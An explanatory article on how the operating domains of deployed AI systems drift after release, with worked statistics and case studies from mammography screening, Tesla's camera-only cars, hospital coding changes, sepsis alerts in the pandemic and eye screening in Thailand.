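# How the operating domains of AI systems shift after deployment, and who is responsible for redefining them

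## What an operating domain is and how it goes out of date

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which the maker of an AI system intends it to work: the places, inputs, equipment, users and tasks. Makers write these conditions into permits, labels, manuals and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Regulators and customers then rely on these written descriptions, which go out of date because roads, hospitals and users keep changing.

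Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a driving feature for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Suppose such a feature runs without trouble for a year, and then the road authority closes a lane to rebuild it. That stretch no longer meets the conditions, because the description excludes construction. When the work ends, the lane reopens as one that reverses direction at rush hour. The software is unchanged and the road meets every condition in the description again, but nobody has ever tested the feature on a reversing lane.

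### What the written conditions record

The vehicle industry calls an operating domain an operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International, the engineering society behind the J3016 standard for automated driving terms, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) criticizes SAE's definition because it gives no clear meaning for "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read it differently.

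Leaving an ODD is often routine. ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, gives the example of a feature that drives in dense freeway traffic and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. Engineers plan for such exits. A Level 3 system, which drives itself but keeps a person in reserve, alerts that person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop unaided. In the case of the reversing lane, the car still meets the written conditions, so there is no exit to plan for.

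The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned SAE's loose list into a taxonomy in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). The standard sorts conditions into scenery (whatever stays in one place), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO wants boundaries to be measurable, so if a system can handle only light rain, the ODD should specify less than 2.5 mm an hour. Conditions can also depend on each other. For example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain.

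Under ISO's drafting rules, a declaration that names a broad attribute covers everything that falls under it, so "rainfall" with no figure means all rainfall. A declaration that names a zone covers everything inside the zone except what it explicitly excludes. A declaration by zone can therefore grow without anybody editing it. If the city builds a tram line inside the boundary, the declaration covers the tram line from the day it opens.

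An ODD leaves out the role of the human driver or dispatcher and the purpose of the trip. Medical regulators begin with those matters. The US rule, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), bases a device's "intended use" on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the device's advertising, its design, or how the firm distributes it. According to DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use*, the US Food and Drug Administration also uses a narrower term, "indications for use", for the disease and the patient population.

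The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators, suggests seven elements for such a statement in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025): the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, and the software's function, including its inputs and outputs. None of them requires a numerical limit like the one in ISO's rain example, so a maker could write "chest X-rays of adults" without limiting the age of the adults or the X-ray machines. IMDRF is stricter about context. It treats otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices, so the same code intended for a specialist clinic and for a patient's home would count as two devices.

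The EU AI Act uses the term "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the maker intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the maker's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The definition prescribes no list of attributes, so an intended purpose is only as precise as the maker's documents. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

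### Declared, tested and encountered domains

The declared domain is the set of conditions the maker wrote down, the tested domain is the set the test data covers, and the encountered domain is the set the system meets in service. People constantly switch between these meanings without saying so, which causes a lot of confusion about "approved" systems.

Suppose a maker declares that a driving system is for use on motorways, day and night, in rain below 2.5 mm an hour. The maker's engineers tested it only by day, but in rain of up to 4 mm an hour. In service, the vehicle encounters all of the following conditions.

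| Encountered condition | Declared? | Tested? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road at noon | Yes | Yes | The test evidence applies |
| Drizzle at midnight | Yes | No | The declaration allows the trip, and no evidence supports it |
| Rain of 3 mm an hour at noon | No | Yes | The system may well cope, but its maker has not promised that |
| Downpour at midnight | No | No | Neither promise nor evidence |

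The row for drizzle at midnight is the worrying one, because anyone who checks the trip against the declaration will find nothing wrong.

ISO has related terms for the conditions a system encounters. The "target operational domain" is the conditions in which people expect the system to work, and the "current operational domain" is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

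Even a short declaration of an operating domain can have two readings. Shakeri gives a three-part example: motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. When Shakeri turns this into logic, the middle part becomes "presence of pedestrian = false", which is a different condition. If a driver walks along the hard shoulder after a breakdown, the law still prohibits pedestrians on that road, so the English sentence holds but the formula does not. The whole purpose of Shakeri's paper is to remove ambiguity, so this example suggests how hard it is to do that in a permit or a manual.

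Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to draw the boundary from recordings instead. Experts, they argue, usually write the ODD early in development and often leave it incomplete, because some dependencies, for instance on weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand. In their method each recorded condition that belongs in the domain becomes an anchor point. Around it sits a function α<sub>i</sub>(x), equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score:

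α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α<sub>i</sub>(x))

A new condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a set threshold. If a recording from outside the domain scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the function that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every such recording falls below the threshold. The team tested this on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case.

The result is a usable map of where the maker has data. It doesn't show whether the system is safe there, since somebody still has to decide which recordings belong inside the domain. The map also has no axis for a condition that nobody thought to record, so the reversing lane would be missing from it too.

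### Distribution shift

Statisticians have a more exact way to describe the gap between the tested and the encountered domain. Write x for an input, such as a camera image or a patient's record, and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each pair of input and right answer turns up. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in the data that the maker used to build or test the model. Drift is shift that develops over time after deployment, though people also use "drift" for the loss of performance that follows.

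The inputs can change while the right answer to each input stays the same. This is a change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night, and 90% of the test images were taken by day. The measured miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If the operator then runs the fleet later, so that half the pedestrians it meets are in the dark, the miss rate rises to 3%, even though the detector's miss rates by day and at night haven't changed.

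Label shift is a change in P(y), or how common each outcome is. Suppose a tool flags 90% of patients who have influenza and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. If one coughing patient in ten has influenza in winter, then among 1,000 patients the tool flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so half its alarms are right. In summer influenza looks the same, but suppose only one coughing patient in a hundred has it. The tool then flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so about one alarm in twelve is right. A doctor who learned in winter how far to trust the alarm will trust it far too much in summer.

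The relation itself, P(y|x), can also change, which is often called concept drift. For example, a city may decide that lanes with a certain marking, previously open to everyone, are now for buses only. The camera image is the same as before, but the right answer has changed from "enter" to "stay out". This kind of change is the hardest to catch because the inputs look normal, so only someone who knows the new right answers can see the errors.

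Real cases mix these kinds of shift. In the influenza example, the chance of illness given an alarm also fell, so P(y|x) changed too, but only because the season changed. The names are most useful for identifying what stayed fixed. If the disease looks the same and has only become rarer, adjusting the alarm threshold may be enough. If the bus lane rule changes, the model needs to learn from new correct answers.

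### Why a locked model can still fail

Engineers call a model "locked" when its parameters never change after release, so that the same input always produces the same output. It sounds like a guarantee of stable performance, and it isn't one. The expected error of a model f is

R(f) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and right answer, and L is the cost of answering f(x) when the truth is y. Locking the model fixes f. It does nothing to P(x, y), which belongs to the roads and the patients. An accuracy figure on a label is a fact about a model and a population together, and it expires when the population does.

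A product that its maker considers locked can also change, even if the maker leaves its own code alone. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists the risk that a device will perform worse after another company changes a general-purpose model inside it.

A continually learning model keeps adjusting its parameters as it receives new data in service. In its 2025 document, IMDRF distinguishes "self-learning" software, which retrains and updates itself, from software whose updates the manufacturer or user controls. It adds that a change may apply to a whole country, one clinic or a single patient. Continual learning can follow a drifting population, which a locked model cannot. But f in the formula is then no longer the function that anyone tested, and if each clinic's copy learns separately, each clinic ends up with a different function.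 Bad or skewed local data can also teach the model wrong patterns.

### Where the mismatch comes from

Sometimes the conditions a device is used in change even though its maker has done nothing. IMDRF says that variation in scanner models, operating systems, patient demographics and local health policies can significantly affect a device's performance. Any of these can change at a hospital in an ordinary year, and the maker may never hear of it.

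An ODD can go out of date because the product changes. Shakeri stresses that an ODD belongs to a particular vehicle system and changes whenever the sensors or design do. Fitting a cheaper camera, for example, can shrink the ODD even if the roads stay the same, and the old test results then describe a version of the car that is no longer in use.

The maker may also take the product somewhere new, such as another city, another country or another group of patients. This ought to be the easiest cause to manage, because the maker decides to do it and can test first. Distributors and sellers can also move a product into new uses, and under the eCFR rule they must provide new labelling if they intend a device for different uses from those its supplier intended. When doctors put a device to an unapproved use, the maker's knowledge of the practice is not enough on its own to make it an intended use.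 The encountered domain can therefore grow a lot while the legal statement of intended use stays the same.

These causes look alike from the outside. A fall in accuracy at one hospital could come from a new scanner, a software update or a new ward, and each needs a different remedy.

### Four ways to respond

The quickest response is to restrict use so that the encountered domain is again within what the evidence covers. An operator can keep vehicles off certain roads, or have them slow down in rain, as in ISO's example. In its guidance on autonomous vehicles, the University of York advises that further restrictions may be necessary where the maker cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions already defined. A restriction that depends on conditions works only if the vehicle or a person can tell when those conditions arise, which runtime monitors are designed to detect.

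The maker can instead alter the system by retraining the model or replacing a sensor. Even if the system then works in the new conditions, it has changed, so at least some of the old evidence no longer applies to it.

Rewriting the declaration takes the least effort of any response and is the easiest to abuse. ISO expects ODD definitions to go through rounds of revision, with conditions added or removed. If a declaration is narrowed to exclude wet roads but use isn't restricted to match, cars can still drive on them, and the change mostly shifts the blame. Widening a declaration requires test data first and, for vehicles under permit, perhaps a regulator's consent. Practical advice on widening can be hard to find. For example, the UK government's guidance for medical software, *Crafting an intended purpose*, does not cover extending or expanding the purpose.

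The last resort is to remove a system from use or from the market. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, "recall" means getting back, taking out of service or disabling systems that operators already have. "Withdrawal" means stopping systems still in the supply chain from reaching the market. How quickly either takes effect depends on where the software runs. A maker can switch off a program on its own server in one step, but copies on phones and hospital computers take longer to trace. IMDRF also warns that app stores and similar channels can leave it unclear who is responsible for a recall.

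## When sensors, equipment and data formats change

A hospital can move an AI system out of its tested domain by updating a scanner. The patients and the AI's code stay the same, but the images change. This is an example of acquisition shift, which is distribution shift caused by a change in how equipment captures, processes or records data.

### From the patient to the score

In a mammogram, or breast X-ray, a detector measures the X-rays that pass through the breast. The machine's software then reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast so that a radiologist can read the image. An AI system turns the pixels of this processed image into a score and compares the score with a threshold. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies mostly work with processed images because hospitals rarely store the unprocessed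 ones for long. The AI therefore depends on another company's software, which that company designed for human eyes and can change in any update.

Suppose an update makes the edges in scans slightly sharper. A radiologist may not notice, but a model trained on softer images, in which a crisp edge often meant a tumour, will now give some healthy tissue a higher tumour score.

If z is the patient and g is the equipment, the model's input is x = g(z). The update changes g, and so changes P(x, y), even though the patient z and the right answer y stay the same. This can be worse than covariate shift, because the same picture may now come from a different kind of patient, which changes P(y|x) too. Similarly, if a car gets a new camera with a different lens, the same road produces different pixels.

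### Why a fixed threshold gives different results

Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. New scanner software then raises every score by 0.5, so anyone whose old score was above 1.145 now crosses the threshold:

P(Z > 1.645 − 0.5) = P(Z > 1.145) ≈ 12.6%

Among 1,000 healthy people, false alarms rise from 50 to 126. Suppose the scores of people who are ill have a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation.

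| Change in the scores | Threshold | Healthy people flagged | Ill people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.645 | 5% | 64% |
| All rise by 0.5 | 1.645 | 12.6% | 80% |
| All fall by 0.5 | 1.645 | 1.6% | 44% |
| All rise by 0.5, and staff move the threshold | 2.145 | 5% | 64% |
| Random noise widens the spread to 1.25, and staff move the threshold | 2.056 | 5% | 48% |

A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise. Staff soon complain about extra alarms, but hardly anyone complains when there are fewer. In this example, the tool now misses more than half of the people who are ill.

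Moving the threshold fully corrects a uniform rise or fall in scores, but not added noise, which makes the scores of ill and healthy people overlap more. Researchers measure how well the scores separate the two groups with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the AUC hasn't dropped after an equipment change, a new threshold may be enough. If it has, the maker probably has to retrain the model or stop using it with that equipment.

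### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

De Vries, Lip and colleagues paused all changes to the mammography machines while they tested an AI reader at NHS Grampian in Scotland (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). They did so because of their 2023 retrospective study of mammograms from the same service.

In the earlier study, the team ran Mia, a commercial program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on routine mammograms from April 2016 to March 2019, which came to 55,916 examinations after exclusions. Human readers had already decided all these cases, so Mia did not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold.

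Kheiron's breast-screening AI, Mia, would have recalled 47.7% of the women in Grampian at the threshold Kheiron had set beforehand (0.1117). The screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic mammography machine, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model Grampian used.

The team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations, which it used to set a local threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, a sudden jump in Mia's recall rate on four of the five machines, at different dates. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, according to the technical data stored in the image headers. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new one. Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8% to 6.9%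 before the upgrades and 2.5% to 7.9% afterwards, so whatever the new software did to the images, it didn't noticeably affect human readers.

The staggered dates make this convincing, because a change in the women attending, or in the season, would have affected the machines at the same time.

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the 45,444 examinations held back for testing, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, and the share of women without cancer whom it correctly did not recall rose from 52.1% to 87.6%. But it also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 277 instead of 298. The first human reader had flagged 261 while recalling only 5.4% of women. Recalibration therefore made Mia's recall rate steady and usable, though still more than twice the human reader's.

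Recalibration also needed more cancer cases than a hospital would have in the week after an upgrade. Few cancers had turned up on the new software, so the team had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases. The study covered one product at one centre, so the threefold jump can't be used to predict how another AI would respond to an upgrade.

At the start, the team knew of no differences between the five machines. Hologic and the screening service could have known about the upgrade, and Kheiron could have read the version number in the image headers, but nobody had a reason to connect the upgrade with Mia until the recall rate jumped. The published account names the four manufacturers whose machines supplied Mia's training images but mentions no limit on software versions. A declaration that listed only the manufacturer, Hologic, would have remained true after the upgrade.

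Even in retrospect, the software version responsible is hard to identify. Mackenzie and colleagues attribute an increase of about fourfold to a later Hologic release, 1.10.0.412. The original study's account, which attributes a threefold increase to version 1.8, is more reliable.

Everyone involved knew about the problem by the time of the live evaluation in 2023, which included 10,889 women. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the start, but according to de Vries and colleagues, time and governance constraints made that impossible, so the team used thresholds derived from the older data. A newer version of Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The team suggests that natural variation or a further change in the machines' software may explain the difference. The evaluation still went well, and the AI helped to find 11 extra cancers, but a hospital can't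 avoid the problem by postponing updates to its machines forever.

### Other scanners and other AI systems

The same Hologic model also affected the results of Google's breast-screening AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI on 115,973 past examinations from five English screening services. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia.

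The team then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites from late 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, its recall rates at the two services involved were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A stricter threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old data, so the threshold was most of the problem. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to new machines and partly to changes in the human readers and the mix of cases.

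A new threshold helped less in a Swiss mammography programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI from iCAD on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. A single threshold flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE and only 5.0% from Philips. At that threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found on the Philips machines. With a threshold chosen for Philips alone, it still missed 8. These numbers are small, and the team chose and assessed each threshold on the same data, which tends to make the results look better than they are. The study also simulated the AI deciding alone, whereas iCAD intends it to assist a human reader.

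The AI's licence covered all three machines, but the screening programme and its radiologists didn't know at first that scores differed between them. iCAD was better placed to suspect this. One of its executives told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed breakdown. The declared domain therefore included Philips machines, with little evidence to support including them. Blum and colleagues say that a programme may have to stop using an AI on a particular machine, and their results seem to support doing so for Philips.

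An update can also help. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) tested several models on ultrasound measurements of breast stiffness from 385 patients, taken with both the old and the new version of the imaging software. They had trained the models on data from the old version. On the new version, one model's AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and another's from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third's fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The patients and the update were the same for all three models, so a hospital can't work out an update's effect without testing each model.

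Changing the settings used to produce a CT image can alter an AI's measurements without lowering its confidence. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) compared an AI's measurements of 155 lung nodules in paired images built from the same raw scans, one with a soft reconstruction filter and one with a sharp filter. The measurements differed by only 0.27 mm on average, but 8 nodules (5.2%) crossed a size limit that doctors use to decide on follow-up. The AI's confidence in its detections did not change significantly, so anyone monitoring only confidence would have missed the problem.

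Reading the image header doesn't always catch such changes. In scans of a test object, Soliman found the same filter label, "STANDARD", on images from two different reconstruction methods. Four simple features calculated from the pixels distinguished the methods almost perfectly. US radiology societies recommended in 2026 that hospitals test AI locally before use, keep an inventory of tools and versions, and define rules for when to stop using it. Soliman argues that hospitals also need to check whether incoming images still match the conditions in which the maker validated the AI. The study used a single detection model, so its general argument is stronger than its specific numbers.

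A maker that listed every piece of equipment approved for use with its AI system would need a long list. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation software in use, and some Siemens machines worked at 150% of the standard X-ray dose. One Hologic version had been in use for ten years. Manufacturers' release notes were not always complete, and hospitals sometimes cannot reverse an update that turns out badly. The audit didn't measure how any of this affects AI.

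Training data can lag far behind the equipment in use. In the roughly 40,000 mammography studies that *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes, one software combination on the old Lorad Selenia accounts for 45.8%, while version 1.8 on the Selenia Dimensions accounts for 2.5%. If the maker of an AI system listed the software versions used to produce its training images in the manual, a hospital could at least check whether they included those on its own machines.

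### Tesla's cars without radar

Tesla's driver-assistance features had combined cameras with radar, which measures distance and relative speed directly. In May 2021 the company began delivering US Model 3 and Model Y cars that relied on cameras alone for these features, under the name Tesla Vision, and announced new limits at the same time.

Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars* reports that Tesla limited Autosteer, which helps keep the car in its lane, to 75 mph and increased its minimum following distance. Some cars might also arrive with two features switched off: Smart Summon, which drives a parked car to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance. Tesla said it would restore the features through software updates.

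*Stuck in Reverse?* (The Truth About Cars, 2021) reported that buyers who had ordered before the change would get a notice in their Tesla accounts before delivery. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, withdrew driver-assistance designations from the cars without radar. Electrek described confusion over which safety features still worked, since Tesla also supplies forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The withdrawal left buyers without the regulator's confirmation that the features worked, though it didn't prove that they had stopped working.

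Tesla loosened the limits over time. When it dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, the Autosteer limit was 80 mph, InsideEVs reported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-testing body, had raised questions about the Model 3 and Model Y but was satisfied after testing them. Tesla later raised the limit to 85 mph, according to ArenaEV, in an update that also left the radar in older cars unused. The higher limits show that Tesla had become more confident, but they are not evidence that the cars were safe at those speeds.

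In this case the maker knew about the change from the start and the software enforced the new speed limit, so the declaration and the actual use narrowed at the same time. That is much better than the outcome with the mammography machines. Still, the restrictions Engadget listed covered speed, distance and particular features but not weather, although its reporter wondered how well cameras alone would work in winter.

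The model name also no longer reliably indicated which equipment a car had. Two Model 3s built a few months apart could have different sensors and different limits. Motor Authority reported that cars for markets outside North America would keep their radar until Tesla decided otherwise. Once an update had switched off the radar in an older car, the owner couldn't tell which system was driving even by checking for a radar under the bumper. A declaration for such a feature has to list the car, the sensors in use and the software version.

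### Hospital records and codes

Models that read patient records depend on how the data was recorded as much as imaging models depend on the scanner. On 1 October 2015, US healthcare moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9 to ICD-10). The code for heart failure, for example, changed from 428 to I50. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* warns that the larger number of codes in ICD-10 can distort comparisons between data from before and after the switch.

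In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, researchers tested the effect by training a neural network on records up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke, then measuring its AUC each month. The AUC declined gradually at first, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. The recorded rates of some important diseases also changed suddenly when the codes changed. The earlier decline must have had other causes, but the timing of the sharp drop strongly suggests that the new codes caused it.

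A federal agency coordinated this switch, so any maker whose model read diagnosis codes could have prepared for it. International regulators already suggest that makers describe their software's inputs, and a specific declaration could have helped too. If a maker had written "diagnoses coded in ICD-9", it would have known when the declaration would stop applying, whereas "diagnoses from the patient's record" would have stayed true while the model got worse.

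A local change of record system gets less publicity. The old system might store heart rate in one field and its replacement in another. A model that reads the old field would then receive no value, even though a nurse has measured the patient's heart rate as usual. The hospital's IT staff know about the new field, but they may not know that a model depends on the old one.

One defence is to group fields by clinical meaning before they reach the model, so that every heart-rate field feeds the same input. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested this on intensive-care records from 2002 to 2012. The worst loss of AUC in predicting deaths was 0.29 with raw fields, enough to make a good model nearly useless, and 0.06 with grouped fields. But people had to define the groups by hand for that one database, and another hospital's system would need clinical experts to define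 new ones.

On the first day of use, live data can already differ from the data used to develop a model, even when the fields have been carefully matched. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that was developed on past records and then connected to a hospital's live system. The developers had mapped each input from the old data to the live data, but the distributions of some inputs still differed.

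## When patients, users and places change

An AI program can leave its tested domain when a hospital starts treating different patients, even if the scanners, record system and program stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that takes over primary care practices in a rural area. The hospital's models then receive records from people who may be unlike those in the training data. Similarly, when a robotaxi company opens in a new city, the roads may be unlike those in its training data.

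### When a condition is rarer

Moving a tool to a new place can make its alarms less reliable, as summer did in the influenza example. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). A specialist clinic uses it on patients, 10% of whom have the condition. A general practice then adopts it, but only 2% of its patients do.

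| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy | 900 | 980 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The last row is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If p is the share of patients who have the condition, then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

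This is easier to see with odds. A flag from this tool multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which raises them from 1:9 to 8:9 in the clinic and from 1:49 to 8:49 in the general practice. The starting odds depend on the patients, so a maker can't promise a PPV without knowing who the patients will be. To reach a PPV of 47% in the general practice at the same sensitivity, the maker would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%.

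Negative results are more reliable in the general practice, where 4 of the 886 people without a flag are ill (0.5%), compared with 20 of 830 in the clinic (2.4%). A doctor there could reasonably keep using the tool to rule the condition out but stop treating a flag as close to a diagnosis.

Real tools produce similar figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a respectable AUC of 0.86, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every true one.

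The arithmetic holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place, and often they don't. Patients at a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. A change of patients can therefore alter every number in the table, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many hospitals saw their patients change in this way within a few weeks.

### Sepsis alerts in the COVID-19 pandemic

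Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital software company Epic Systems. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 on their chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, according to Karandeep Singh, who headed its clinical AI committee (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

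Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients had one. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363, so 21% of patients had one.

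The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier people away. Their absence would raise the percentage of patients with an alert, but it couldn't raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day probably came from patients who were sicker than usual, or ill in a different way.

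It is less clear how many of these alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be a change in P(y|x), since a fever was much more likely to mean COVID-19 in April 2020 than in January. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, and wrote only that dataset shift could have caused the increase. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but Wong and colleagues point out that even a correct alert might not have helped much, because many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

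Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's clinical AI committee, that committee made the decision. The published accounts contain no mention of an instruction from Epic or a regulator. The committee relied mainly on nurses' reports that they were getting more alerts than they could handle. Wong's count, which showed that the pause had coincided with a real increase in alerts, was published in November 2021.

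Nurses' complaints are weak evidence by research standards, but they were probably enough to justify a pause that the committee could reverse. The paused tool was also a weak one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reviews a separate test of the Epic model at a large academic centre. The model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Still, neither Wong's team nor Finlayson's reported whether patients did better or worse without the alerts.

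Michigan Medicine's current *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* is much more detailed about adopting a tool than about stopping one. It requires a unanimous vote of the members present to endorse a tool and provides for new models to run in the background for six months first, but it sets no test for turning a tool off. The committee meets monthly, with extra meetings if necessary. At the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert rose from 11% to 21% in two weeks, so a hospital needs someone with the authority to act between meetings.

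### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to read them. Google's AI could in principle give a result within ten minutes, and it was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

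*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at 11 Thai clinics used a system built by Google. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing the nurses. Google had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

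Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For someone without a car, or who couldn't easily take time off work, this could be worse than the old wait. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images. The internet connection also slowed screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day, though people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

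The clinics met most of the criteria that a label would record for the system's declared domain. The patients had diabetes, the images showed retinas, and MIT Technology Review reports that the system's European CE mark covered Thailand. The clinics would have known to expect problems if a label had also specified the lighting, the upload speed and the number of patients an hour.

Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution because it stops the model from classifying images unlike those it was tested on. But if the accuracy figure covers only accepted images, it overstates how well the service works. A tool could be right about every image it accepts and still send a fifth of its healthy patients on an unnecessary journey by rejecting their images.

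The researchers changed the procedure without changing the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. This was fairly easy to arrange in a supervised study. An ordinary clinic would need a specialist with time to review the images, and the shortage of specialists was the reason for trying the AI.

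The model itself worked well on Thai patients. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) describes a trial in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020, in which the same Google system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. A regulator who saw only that figure would have missed most of what the nurses complained about, because accuracy doesn't measure how useful a system is in a clinic.

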